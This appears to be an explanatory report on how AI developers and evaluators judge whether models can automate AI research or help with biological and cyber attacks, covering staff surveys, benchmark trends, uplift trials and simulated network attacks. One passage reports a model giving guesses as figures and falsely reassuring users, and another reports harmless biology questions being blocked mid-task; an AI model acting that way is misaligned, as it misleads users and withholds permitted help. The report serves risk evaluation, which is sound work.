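During 2026, Anthropic repeatedly had to decide whether its models could automate AI research. Such a model might speed up the development of its successor, which could speed up the one after that, leaving people less time to notice new dangers. Early in the year, Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of staff who had used the models. By November, METR was trying to answer a related question using benchmark scores and company records, and its conclusion was less reassuring.

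### Sixteen opinions of Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a fuller risk assessment. In February 2026, the threshold for AI research was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company could easily rule out this ability in models that scored below a certain level on its tests, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached that level.

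The tests included forecasting time series, training a language model and writing a compiler. Low scores on short tasks like these would have been good evidence that the model could not do a researcher's job, but high scores did not prove that it could. Because the scores were not low, Anthropic relied on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees.

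The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers. Anthropic then messaged those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

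After the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50%. The remaining person never answered the question directly, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a "no".

When Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, to the standard that the higher threshold would require. This made it less dependent on the survey, because the precaution would still be in place if the 16 employees were wrong about Opus 4.6.

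### METR's objections to the survey

METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* grades the problems with Anthropic's argument. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, while a "minor" one is very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

| Problem | METR's grade | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Answer scale |
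| Staff may misjudge AI's effect on their work | Significant | Calibration |
| AI research stood in for all research | Significant | Task-mix skew |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant | Gap in the argument |
| The title and wording leaned towards ruling the threshold out | Minor | Framing |
| Anthropic followed up only answers that implied higher risk | Minor | One-sided checking |
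| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Small sample |

Anthropic would have received the same answers whether all fifteen people had privately put the chance at 45% or 1%, but only 1% would support a claim that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people give any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The key question appeared in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

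The follow-up could have lowered the answers further. Some of the eleven people who chose the lowest answer may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining that the model had to replace a senior colleague, but Anthropic did not check. Rechecking only the high answers corrects only the mistakes that overstate the risk. People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of the messages, but had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Sending the same question to all 16 people would have avoided most of this problem.

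The sample was also small. If the fifteen people were a random sample of research staff, up to about 18% of all such staff could still have thought the model more likely than not to meet the threshold. In the initial answers, five of 16 people declined to choose the lowest option, so the share of all research staff who would do the same could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 59%. A survey of 160 people would narrow these ranges, but it would not correct for leading questions or a skew in the tasks that staff had in common.

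METR's concern about calibration came partly from its 2025 trial, in which developers badly misjudged AI's effect on tasks they had just finished. Anthropic's staff had the harder task of imagining what a model could do with three months of better tools. METR was especially sceptical of such judgments from people who had spent little time with a model. It asked Anthropic to report what access respondents had to the model, and for how long.

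It is less clear whether the respondents' own tasks skewed their answers. The threshold concerned a job at Anthropic, so they had less need to generalise than the prototype builder in the opening example. But in Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff said they mostly gave Claude self-contained, easily checked work. If the 16 did the same with Opus 4.6, they had seen little of how it handled long, loosely defined projects. They could have wrongly assumed that it would fail at those projects, or that its success on smaller tasks would carry over. A record of what each person had tried would help show which mistake was more likely.

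Incentives could also have biased the answers in either direction. Staff might have been reluctant to say the model had crossed the threshold if that meant extra work around the time of its release, but people who build a product may also overrate it. METR's review does not measure either effect.

### One field standing in for all research

Anthropic wanted to show that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, including those relevant to weapons. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it was the one the report's writers "understand best". Nearly all the evidence came from AI research, although the target tasks covered many sciences.

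This is task-mix skew across a whole institution. A company full of AI researchers can easily tell when a model chooses a poor AI experiment, but it has less basis for judging a model's choice of experiment in virology. The survey would still have been about AI research even with neutral wording, better answer options and hundreds of staff responding.

The choice of field may nevertheless have been cautious. AI research involves a lot of programming and often gives quick feedback, both of which suit current models. If models will automate AI research before other fields, then finding that they can't yet automate it suggests that they can't automate the others either. METR thought this was probably true, but wanted Anthropic to argue for it, for example by comparing models with human experts in several fields.

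The order matters because Anthropic's claim covered every field. Suppose a model could do 40% of the work in AI research, 10% in most laboratory sciences and 90% in one dangerous field that relies mainly on computer simulation. The average could be well below 40%, but that one field would undermine the claim. METR did not investigate this possibility closely, because it also lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

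METR's other objection was that AI could be dangerous before it automated a whole job. Research could become much faster if models did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction, and Anthropic's question about replacing a researcher would not detect this speedup.

### Why METR still agreed

METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic had privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it, and METR found these helpful but insufficient. METR also had its own test results, and by then the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of research.

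Public use is good evidence on this point because it includes many tasks that Anthropic's staff would never try. A chemist or a hospital statistician may find an ability or a weakness that an AI researcher would miss. However, people don't report everything they find, and those who automate dangerous research have good reason to hide it. The evidence also came too late to inform the decision to release the model, and there would be no such evidence for a model that the company never released.

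### The fourfold gain from Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic had changed the threshold and was assessing Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it had not released to the public. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the assessment, the new threshold is met if a model can replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers as a group at a competitive cost, or if the automation of AI research speeds up AI progress dramatically, for instance by doubling its pace.

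Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The main reason was again the experience of staff, who had used the model extensively in their daily work and explored how much of that work it could automate. The model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones.

Anthropic had also polled 130 staff in March. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. This is consistent with the finding that the model could not replace researchers. If a model instantly did three-quarters of everyone's work, people could produce four times as much while still having to do the remaining quarter themselves.

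Anthropic took the poll seriously but did not infer from the fourfold productivity gain that AI progress was four times as fast. It estimated that staff productivity gains alone would have to be about ten times as large, or roughly 40x, to double the pace of progress.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed both figures. Redwood pointed out that Anthropic had not explained what it meant by productivity. If 4x meant that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings, Redwood would expect AI to automate coding much sooner than it had previously thought. But Redwood's low-confidence guess for Anthropic was only about 1.55x.

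Redwood converts a gain in the speed of staff into a gain in AI progress with a simple formula:

gain in research = (gain for staff)^0.55

gain in AI progress = ⅔ × gain in research + ⅓

The exponent is below 1 because faster researchers still need computing power for their experiments. The second line assumes that research produces two-thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs produce the rest at an unchanged rate. The table applies the formula to several estimates, including Kwa's, which is based on how much code Anthropic's staff produced.

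| Gain for staff | Where the figure comes from | Gain in research | Gain in AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | Redwood's guess | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2.5x | Kwa's central estimate | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 4x | Median answer in Anthropic's poll | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 5.3x | Needed for a doubling, by this formula | 2.5x | 2.0x |
| 40x | Needed for a doubling, according to Anthropic | 7.6x | 5.4x |

On Redwood's assumptions, a true 4x gain would have put Anthropic close to its threshold. But Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for the exponent, and within that range a 4x gain for staff would speed up AI progress by 1.3x to 2.1x. The formula also becomes less reliable for very large gains such as 40x.

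The poll and Anthropic's discount could both be reasonable if respondents were comparing how fast they did their current tasks. METR's worker survey showed that such a speed gain can be larger than the gain in the value of people's work, so the poll's 4x could correspond to a much smaller figure in Redwood's formula. Anthropic published too little about the poll for outsiders to tell whether respondents were making that comparison.

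As a remedy, Redwood proposed asking staff who understood the different definitions of productivity and had thought about AI forecasting. It considered their views more useful than those of an unbiased sample of all employees. Choosing such staff should reduce confusion about the question, but people with the same interests may also do similar work. It would help to ask them what AI had changed in each part of their job before asking for an overall estimate.

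### What the amount of code can show

Kwa avoided relying on staff opinion by starting from the eightfold rise in code merged by Anthropic's contributors. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that this rise almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain.

AI-written code may be wordier than human code, but that probably can't explain most of the rise in code per person. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the next quarter. The newer models did not seem much wordier to Kwa than earlier ones.

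Kwa also explains how researchers could produce much more even if, as Anthropic believed, the pace of AI progress was well short of doubling. A researcher who produces 2.8 times as much still has to wait for experiments, so research as a whole may be only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic reported that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. Code volume is a poor measure of research judgment, since deciding not to run a useless experiment may produce no code.

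Claude's share of Anthropic's code kept growing. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) takes its figure from an October securities filing. In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

Kwa's calculation is much less precise for a 45-fold increase than for an eightfold one. An eightfold increase gives a gain close to 2.8x under a wide range of assumptions about how far coding can substitute for other research work. In the same equations, a 45-fold increase gives about 5x if coding substitutes fairly poorly and almost 10x if it substitutes fairly well. The two code figures also use different baseline years, so the 45-fold result is only a rough guide.

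In September, Anthropic tried to measure Claude's share of research more directly. It estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models instead of its staff. Staff and models may both misjudge work whose value becomes clear only later.

### The August Risk Report

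Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model the company called Model 2. It described the situation as of 15 July, a month before publication. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

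Anthropic now had evidence from an index of benchmark scores as well as from staff. For Mythos 5, released in June, it had also reviewed 886 internal uses and collected examples of the model falling short of human researchers. Specific failures are easier to check than a general opinion, but a list of them doesn't show how often the model did well. To estimate a success rate, Anthropic would have to choose the uses without knowing how they turned out.

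A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had taken effect in July. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy required a fuller response if Anthropic observed or expected progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and if the acceleration was plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

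Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had substantially sped up its research, though by less than 2x. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97x acceleration.

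The public wording could have meant anything from 1x to just under 2x, so readers could not tell whether the margin was comfortable or almost zero. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The lowest answer in the Opus 4.6 survey had caused a similar problem. Here the problem was how Anthropic reported its estimate, regardless of which tasks it came from.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both could be true, because an early warning is meant to prompt preparation before the danger becomes high.

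### METR's November assessment

METR published a broader assessment of Anthropic on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined internal records and held about 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

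The records covered benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. METR also recorded when each model became available to most employees. A model can start to speed up research on that date even if it is never released to the public, so release dates alone would be misleading.

Unreleased models also affected the estimated trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models' scores could show a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Including the newer internal models makes a lasting acceleration more likely. Judging from public models alone also relies on a skewed sample, this time of models rather than tasks.

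METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI benchmark index. METR compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

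The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the test questions are. METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so 1.1x to 2.9x is a more realistic range than the interval.

Two things could explain why the figure falls to 1.4x when all developers are included. Earlier Anthropic models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make later models appear to improve more than they did. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4x could understate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models.

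The choice of baseline also affects whether Anthropic has met the policy's threshold. The threshold refers to the fastest earlier sustained rate of progress, but METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained rate were 20% higher than METR's baseline, for example, the 1.9x would fall to about 1.6x, below the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, nevertheless concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

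METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October, but called this figure substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said AI had led people to try ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Staff disagreed about AI's share, so this part of the assessment still depended on judgment, although METR now had records to check that judgment against.

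Readers outside the company have much less evidence to check. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR said which conclusions depended on redacted material. METR's judgment may be better informed than the published figures suggest, but outsiders can't tell how well the redacted evidence supports the 80%.

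### What replaced staff opinion

In its November assessment, METR relied on benchmark trends and company records for much of the evidence that the staff survey had provided in February. METR still used interviews, but mainly to interpret the records. It gave little weight to the October polls behind the 12x figure, in which staff had voted with emoji on Slack.

Cotra argues that the polls may not have been far off. If researchers' ideas and training compute both contribute to progress, ideas must improve two to three times as fast for progress to double. If finding ideas depends equally on labour and computing power, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Discoveries also get harder to make, so Cotra guesses that labour now has to speed up about 10x. Under Redwood's formula, a 5.3x speedup is enough to double progress, and a 12x speedup almost triples it. METR's central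 estimate of 2x therefore can't confirm the polls without a better model of how research works.

Benchmarks avoid leading questions, social pressure and misremembered time savings, but they have a different bias. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. METR limited its main claim to well-specified tasks for this reason. If the rate of progress had doubled on those tasks and stayed the same on all others, an even mix of the two would show a 1.5x acceleration. Staff experience could still help, because researchers see the less clearly defined work that benchmarks leave out.

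OpenAI and Google DeepMind also assess whether their models can speed up AI research, but their public documents from 2025 relied more on tests than on staff opinion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set one threshold at a model that would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. To assess this, OpenAI tested, among other things, whether models could reproduce code changes made by its own engineers. Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks developed by METR. Neither company appears to have published a staff survey that influenced a decision as much as Anthropic's survey of 16 people. Company leaders still had to judge what the test results meant for real research, and OpenAI's use of its own engineers' work could produce an institutional skew like Anthropic's. Both companies may have changed their methods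 since.

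## Biological and cyber tests: written answers versus hands-on work

Developers cannot have someone try to make a biological weapon to find out whether a model would help. They therefore run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, on tasks that only resemble the harmful work. In biology, these tasks are usually expert-level written questions or planning exercises, and occasionally laboratory work. In 2025, researchers tested models of about the same generation on all three kinds of task. The models helped novices a great deal with written questions but much less with laboratory work.

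### Expert-level written questions

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), created by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology, described in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Each question presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and the answers are hard to find with a web search. SecureBio left out material it considered too hazardous.

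Virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of them, even in their own specialities. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

The scoring rule makes this gap look wider than it is. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. If every question had five statements, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and a model that judged 90% correctly would score about 59%. The model is clearly better, but virologists who score 22% could still be judging most statements correctly.

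Evaluators can also reach different conclusions from different written tests. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model beat the human average of 40% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio. But on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, no model reached 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI had rewritten the protocol questions so that models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, a format it considered harder and more realistic.

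A model's own score doesn't show how much it would help a person. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says this of the VCT, and adds that the test doesn't measure success in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues studied how much models help people by giving 57 novices written and computer-based biology tasks, some with a choice of AI models and some with only the internet. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts, who had used the internet but no AI, on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the results on the multiple-choice and short-answer tests come from only ten of the novices.

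### Planning exercises

Anthropic tested something closer to a whole project when it assessed Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Of the seven AI developers the Future of Life Institute compared that July, only Anthropic had a human uplift trial of this kind.

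The plans averaged 25% in the internet group, which had no model, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic divided the Opus 4 average by the internet group's to get an uplift of 2.53x. It had decided in advance that an uplift of up to 2.8x would keep the risk acceptable and that 5x would add significant risk. With groups this small, chance can easily change the ratio. If the internet group had averaged 20%, the same Opus 4 plans would have given an uplift of 3.15x. An uplift of 5x was also impossible, because perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the internet group's. Anthropic had an alternative trigger based on raw scores, which Opus 4 did not meet.

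Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so a person who followed one of the better plans might have got further than someone with a worse plan but still failed. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, which also involve practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

Later models also had mixed results. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes another planning trial. No participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both greatly improved by the model and credible enough to carry out.

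### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest published trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, but no teacher or written protocols.

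The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%). Both groups did much worse than experts had forecast, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

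The secondary outcomes look somewhat better for AI. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step in 21 of the 22 cases. People who made this kind of progress might succeed if they had more than eight weeks.

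| Setting and measure | Result with AI, relative to without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Written and computer-based tasks: accuracy | 4.2x | 2.6x to 6.9x |
| Planning with Claude Opus 4: rubric score | 2.5x | not reported |
| Laboratory: success on a typical task, from a pooled estimate | 1.4x | 0.7x to 2.6x |
| Laboratory: success on all three core tasks | 0.8x | 0.2x to 2.6x |

These ratios are not strictly comparable. They measure different outcomes, such as accuracy, the quality of a plan or a living cell culture, and a ratio can't rise as far when many people succeed without help. More than half of the internet group grew cells, so AI could not have raised success on that task by more than about 1.8x. But this limit can't explain the result for the three core tasks, where over 90% of the internet group failed and AI could have raised success much more.

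### Why the settings disagree

Part of the difference probably comes from tacit skill, which people learn by watching and doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how a careful person handles equipment, which a written answer can only describe.

Tacit skill can't be the whole explanation. Growing cells supposedly depends on it, yet more people than expected succeeded with only the internet. The models also made factual errors, often recommending the wrong materials for one of the other core tasks. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often.

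A written test also leaves less for the model's user to do, because the question already identifies the problem, leaves out irrelevant details and uses the right technical terms. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter and think of a useful question. Even on written tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices who could use them. The novices could have copied the models' answers, so they must have done worse because they asked poor questions or overruled good advice.

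More practice with AI might have helped the laboratory novices. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined pictures of their work. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Heavy use may not make people better at asking questions, or people who were struggling may have asked more of them.

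The trial also shows how experience with a model changes opinions of it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had the models came to think they were less helpful, while people doing the same tasks without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Finally, graders can give credit for work that looks right on paper but would fail in practice. If nine of a plan's ten essential steps are correct and the tenth would make the plan fail, a rubric that averages the steps still gives it 90%. This is how plans in Anthropic's trial could average 63% when all of them had critical failures. Automatic grading has the same weakness. Anthropic intends to drop one biological design test because its grader may pass designs that would not work and reject others that might.

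### Can experts judge how much a novice would gain?

Developers also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists question a model at length and judge how much it could help someone cause harm. The specialists can recognise a dangerous answer, but they may misjudge how much it would help a beginner.

In a hypothetical example, an expert would succeed at a project 70% of the time without a model and 80% with one. A novice would succeed 5% of the time without the model and 25% with it, or 50% if an expert were there to catch the model's mistakes. The model therefore improves the success rate of a novice working alone by 20 percentage points. An expert who judges the model by how much it helps them would estimate a gain of only 10 points, because they already knew most of what it said. An expert who imagines a novice following the corrected advice would estimate 45.

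Red-teamers can therefore be wrong in either direction, depending on how they approach the question. Anthropic's 2026 scale mixes the two approaches. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4, which means that the model "saves expert meaningful time" and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. This score gives some indication of how much an expert gains, but a novice could gain much more or much less from the same model.

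Anthropic saw signs that expertise affects how well people use Mythos 5.1. The model sometimes gave figures that turned out to be guesses, or reassured people about obstacles until they challenged it. Users who knew how to question its advice caught more of these errors, while other users carried them forward. If red-teamers correct such mistakes without noticing how much knowledge this takes, they will overrate the model's help to novices.

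Another exercise suggests that the model can make up for some missing expertise. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams with plant specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. However, even the generalist teams were far from novices, since each had a PhD-level microbiologist and a skilled AI user, and no team had to make its plan work in practice.

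The laboratory trial does not settle how much expertise matters. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that biology experience changed how much AI helped people grow cells, but they had deliberately recruited people with hardly any laboratory practice. Comparing novices with trained virologists on the same laboratory tasks would give a better idea of whether experts overrate or underrate the help that novices get.

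### Isolated hacking challenges and simulated networks

Cyber tests can come closer to the real task because a tester can attack a simulated company without harming anyone. The simplest tests are isolated challenges, often called capture-the-flag exercises, in which a person or model exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. A real attacker usually has to chain many steps across several computers.

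The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The model solved about 93% of practitioner-level challenges and 73% of expert-level ones, The Decoder reported. AISI also built two simulated networks, which it describes in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. One requires a 32-step attack on a company, and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

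Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* gives the model's success rate on the company network as 6 out of 10. That is higher than its challenge scores alone might suggest. If it had a 93% chance of completing each step and could not retry, it would complete all 32 steps only about 10% of the time. But many of the steps were probably easier than the challenges, and a model can try again when something fails. The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulations. A more realistic setting made the models look less dangerous in biology, but it did not do so in these cyber tests.

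Evaluators' judgments also depend on how much computing power they let a model use. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each doubling of the computing budget added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. An evaluator with a small budget could therefore conclude that a model can't complete an attack, even though an attacker with a larger budget could get it to do so.

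The simulations still make some things easier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include defenders who fight back, since models may soon beat most isolated challenges and undefended networks. Some evidence suggests that the skills carry over to real systems. In another AISI experiment, a model found a five-step attack on a real cloud system, at a cost of less than £150, that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data.

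AISI also commissioned a randomised trial of people using AI. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 participants three attack chains to complete, half of them with AI. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, but they suggest that experts who judged by their own gains would underestimate how much AI helps beginners. AI helped novices most with the opening questions, as it had helped laboratory novices get started and make partial progress.

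The trial and AISI's simulations may seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is because they tested different things. The trial ended in January 2026 and used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, which slowed some of them down. The trial also measured what people could do with a model's help, whereas in the simulations a model carried out the attack. If agents can do the whole job, a novice's inability to follow advice matters much less, though biology still requires a person or machine to do the physical work.

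### What the latest system cards rely on

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's cards from late 2026 separate two biological thresholds. The known-weapon threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make an existing kind of weapon. The novel-weapon threshold covers models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind.

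Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with written questions, automated design tasks, planning exercises and red-teaming. Its list of tests does not include one of novices working in a laboratory. Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident about the known-weapon threshold and treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it. It did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

The decision that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the novel-weapon threshold depended more on human judgment, particularly the judgment that the model made poor strategic choices and lacked original ideas. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with the decision but objected that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. Only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons; two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third rated it zero. With so few raters,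 replacing one could change the overall impression. The reviewers also wanted an independent organisation to check Anthropic's unpublished evidence.

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 again used a planning exercise with a 16-hour limit. In results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no plan so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants were judging whether they could have produced their reports without AI, while the graders were judging whether the reports would work. The participants may also have been wrong, because they had to imagine working without AI, and the programmers in METR's trial did that badly.

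Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel-weapon threshold but wanted to know what score would have counted as crossing it. Without a score set in advance, each model could improve slightly on the last without any one improvement seeming large enough to change the decision.

### Acting on the most alarming result

A cautious developer could respond to these disagreements by acting on whichever setting makes the model look most dangerous, because a biological attack could kill a very large number of people and an unnecessary safeguard can be removed later. Laboratory trials are also slow. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, when developers had already released stronger models. A developer that waited for such results before adding safeguards would release each model without knowing how much it helped with laboratory work.

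Anthropic followed much of this reasoning with Opus 4. The uplift in its planning trial was slightly below the level Anthropic had called acceptable. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold, but it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule that out.

The rule becomes less useful once a test is too easy for every new model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the virologists' average on the VCT before Opus 4 appeared. A developer who treated that score as decisive would have to restrict every later model of similar ability, even if the models differed widely in how much they helped people. Adding more tests also makes false alarms more likely. If five independent tests each had a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting danger, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did.

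These errors matter because much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines and treat disease. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Some users said that harmless requests had stopped their sessions halfway through a task. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that cut these diversions by about 85%. The company had therefore come to judge most of the diverted questions safe enough for Fable 5 to answer.

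Anthropic's tests had also found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, so the company kept restrictions on more sensitive work, including parts of virology. Biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. This means the restrictions hinder researchers who pass the checks less, though they still have to apply, and it doesn't help those who are turned down.

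## Expert forecasts and surveys

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so anyone preparing for future AI has to rely on forecasts. Many of these come from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for structured judgments or probabilities about things they can't measure directly. If people's own tasks distort their view of today's models, their forecasts should be distorted too, and people who do different work should make different errors. So far there is little evidence that errors differ by type of work, though few surveys have collected the data to check.

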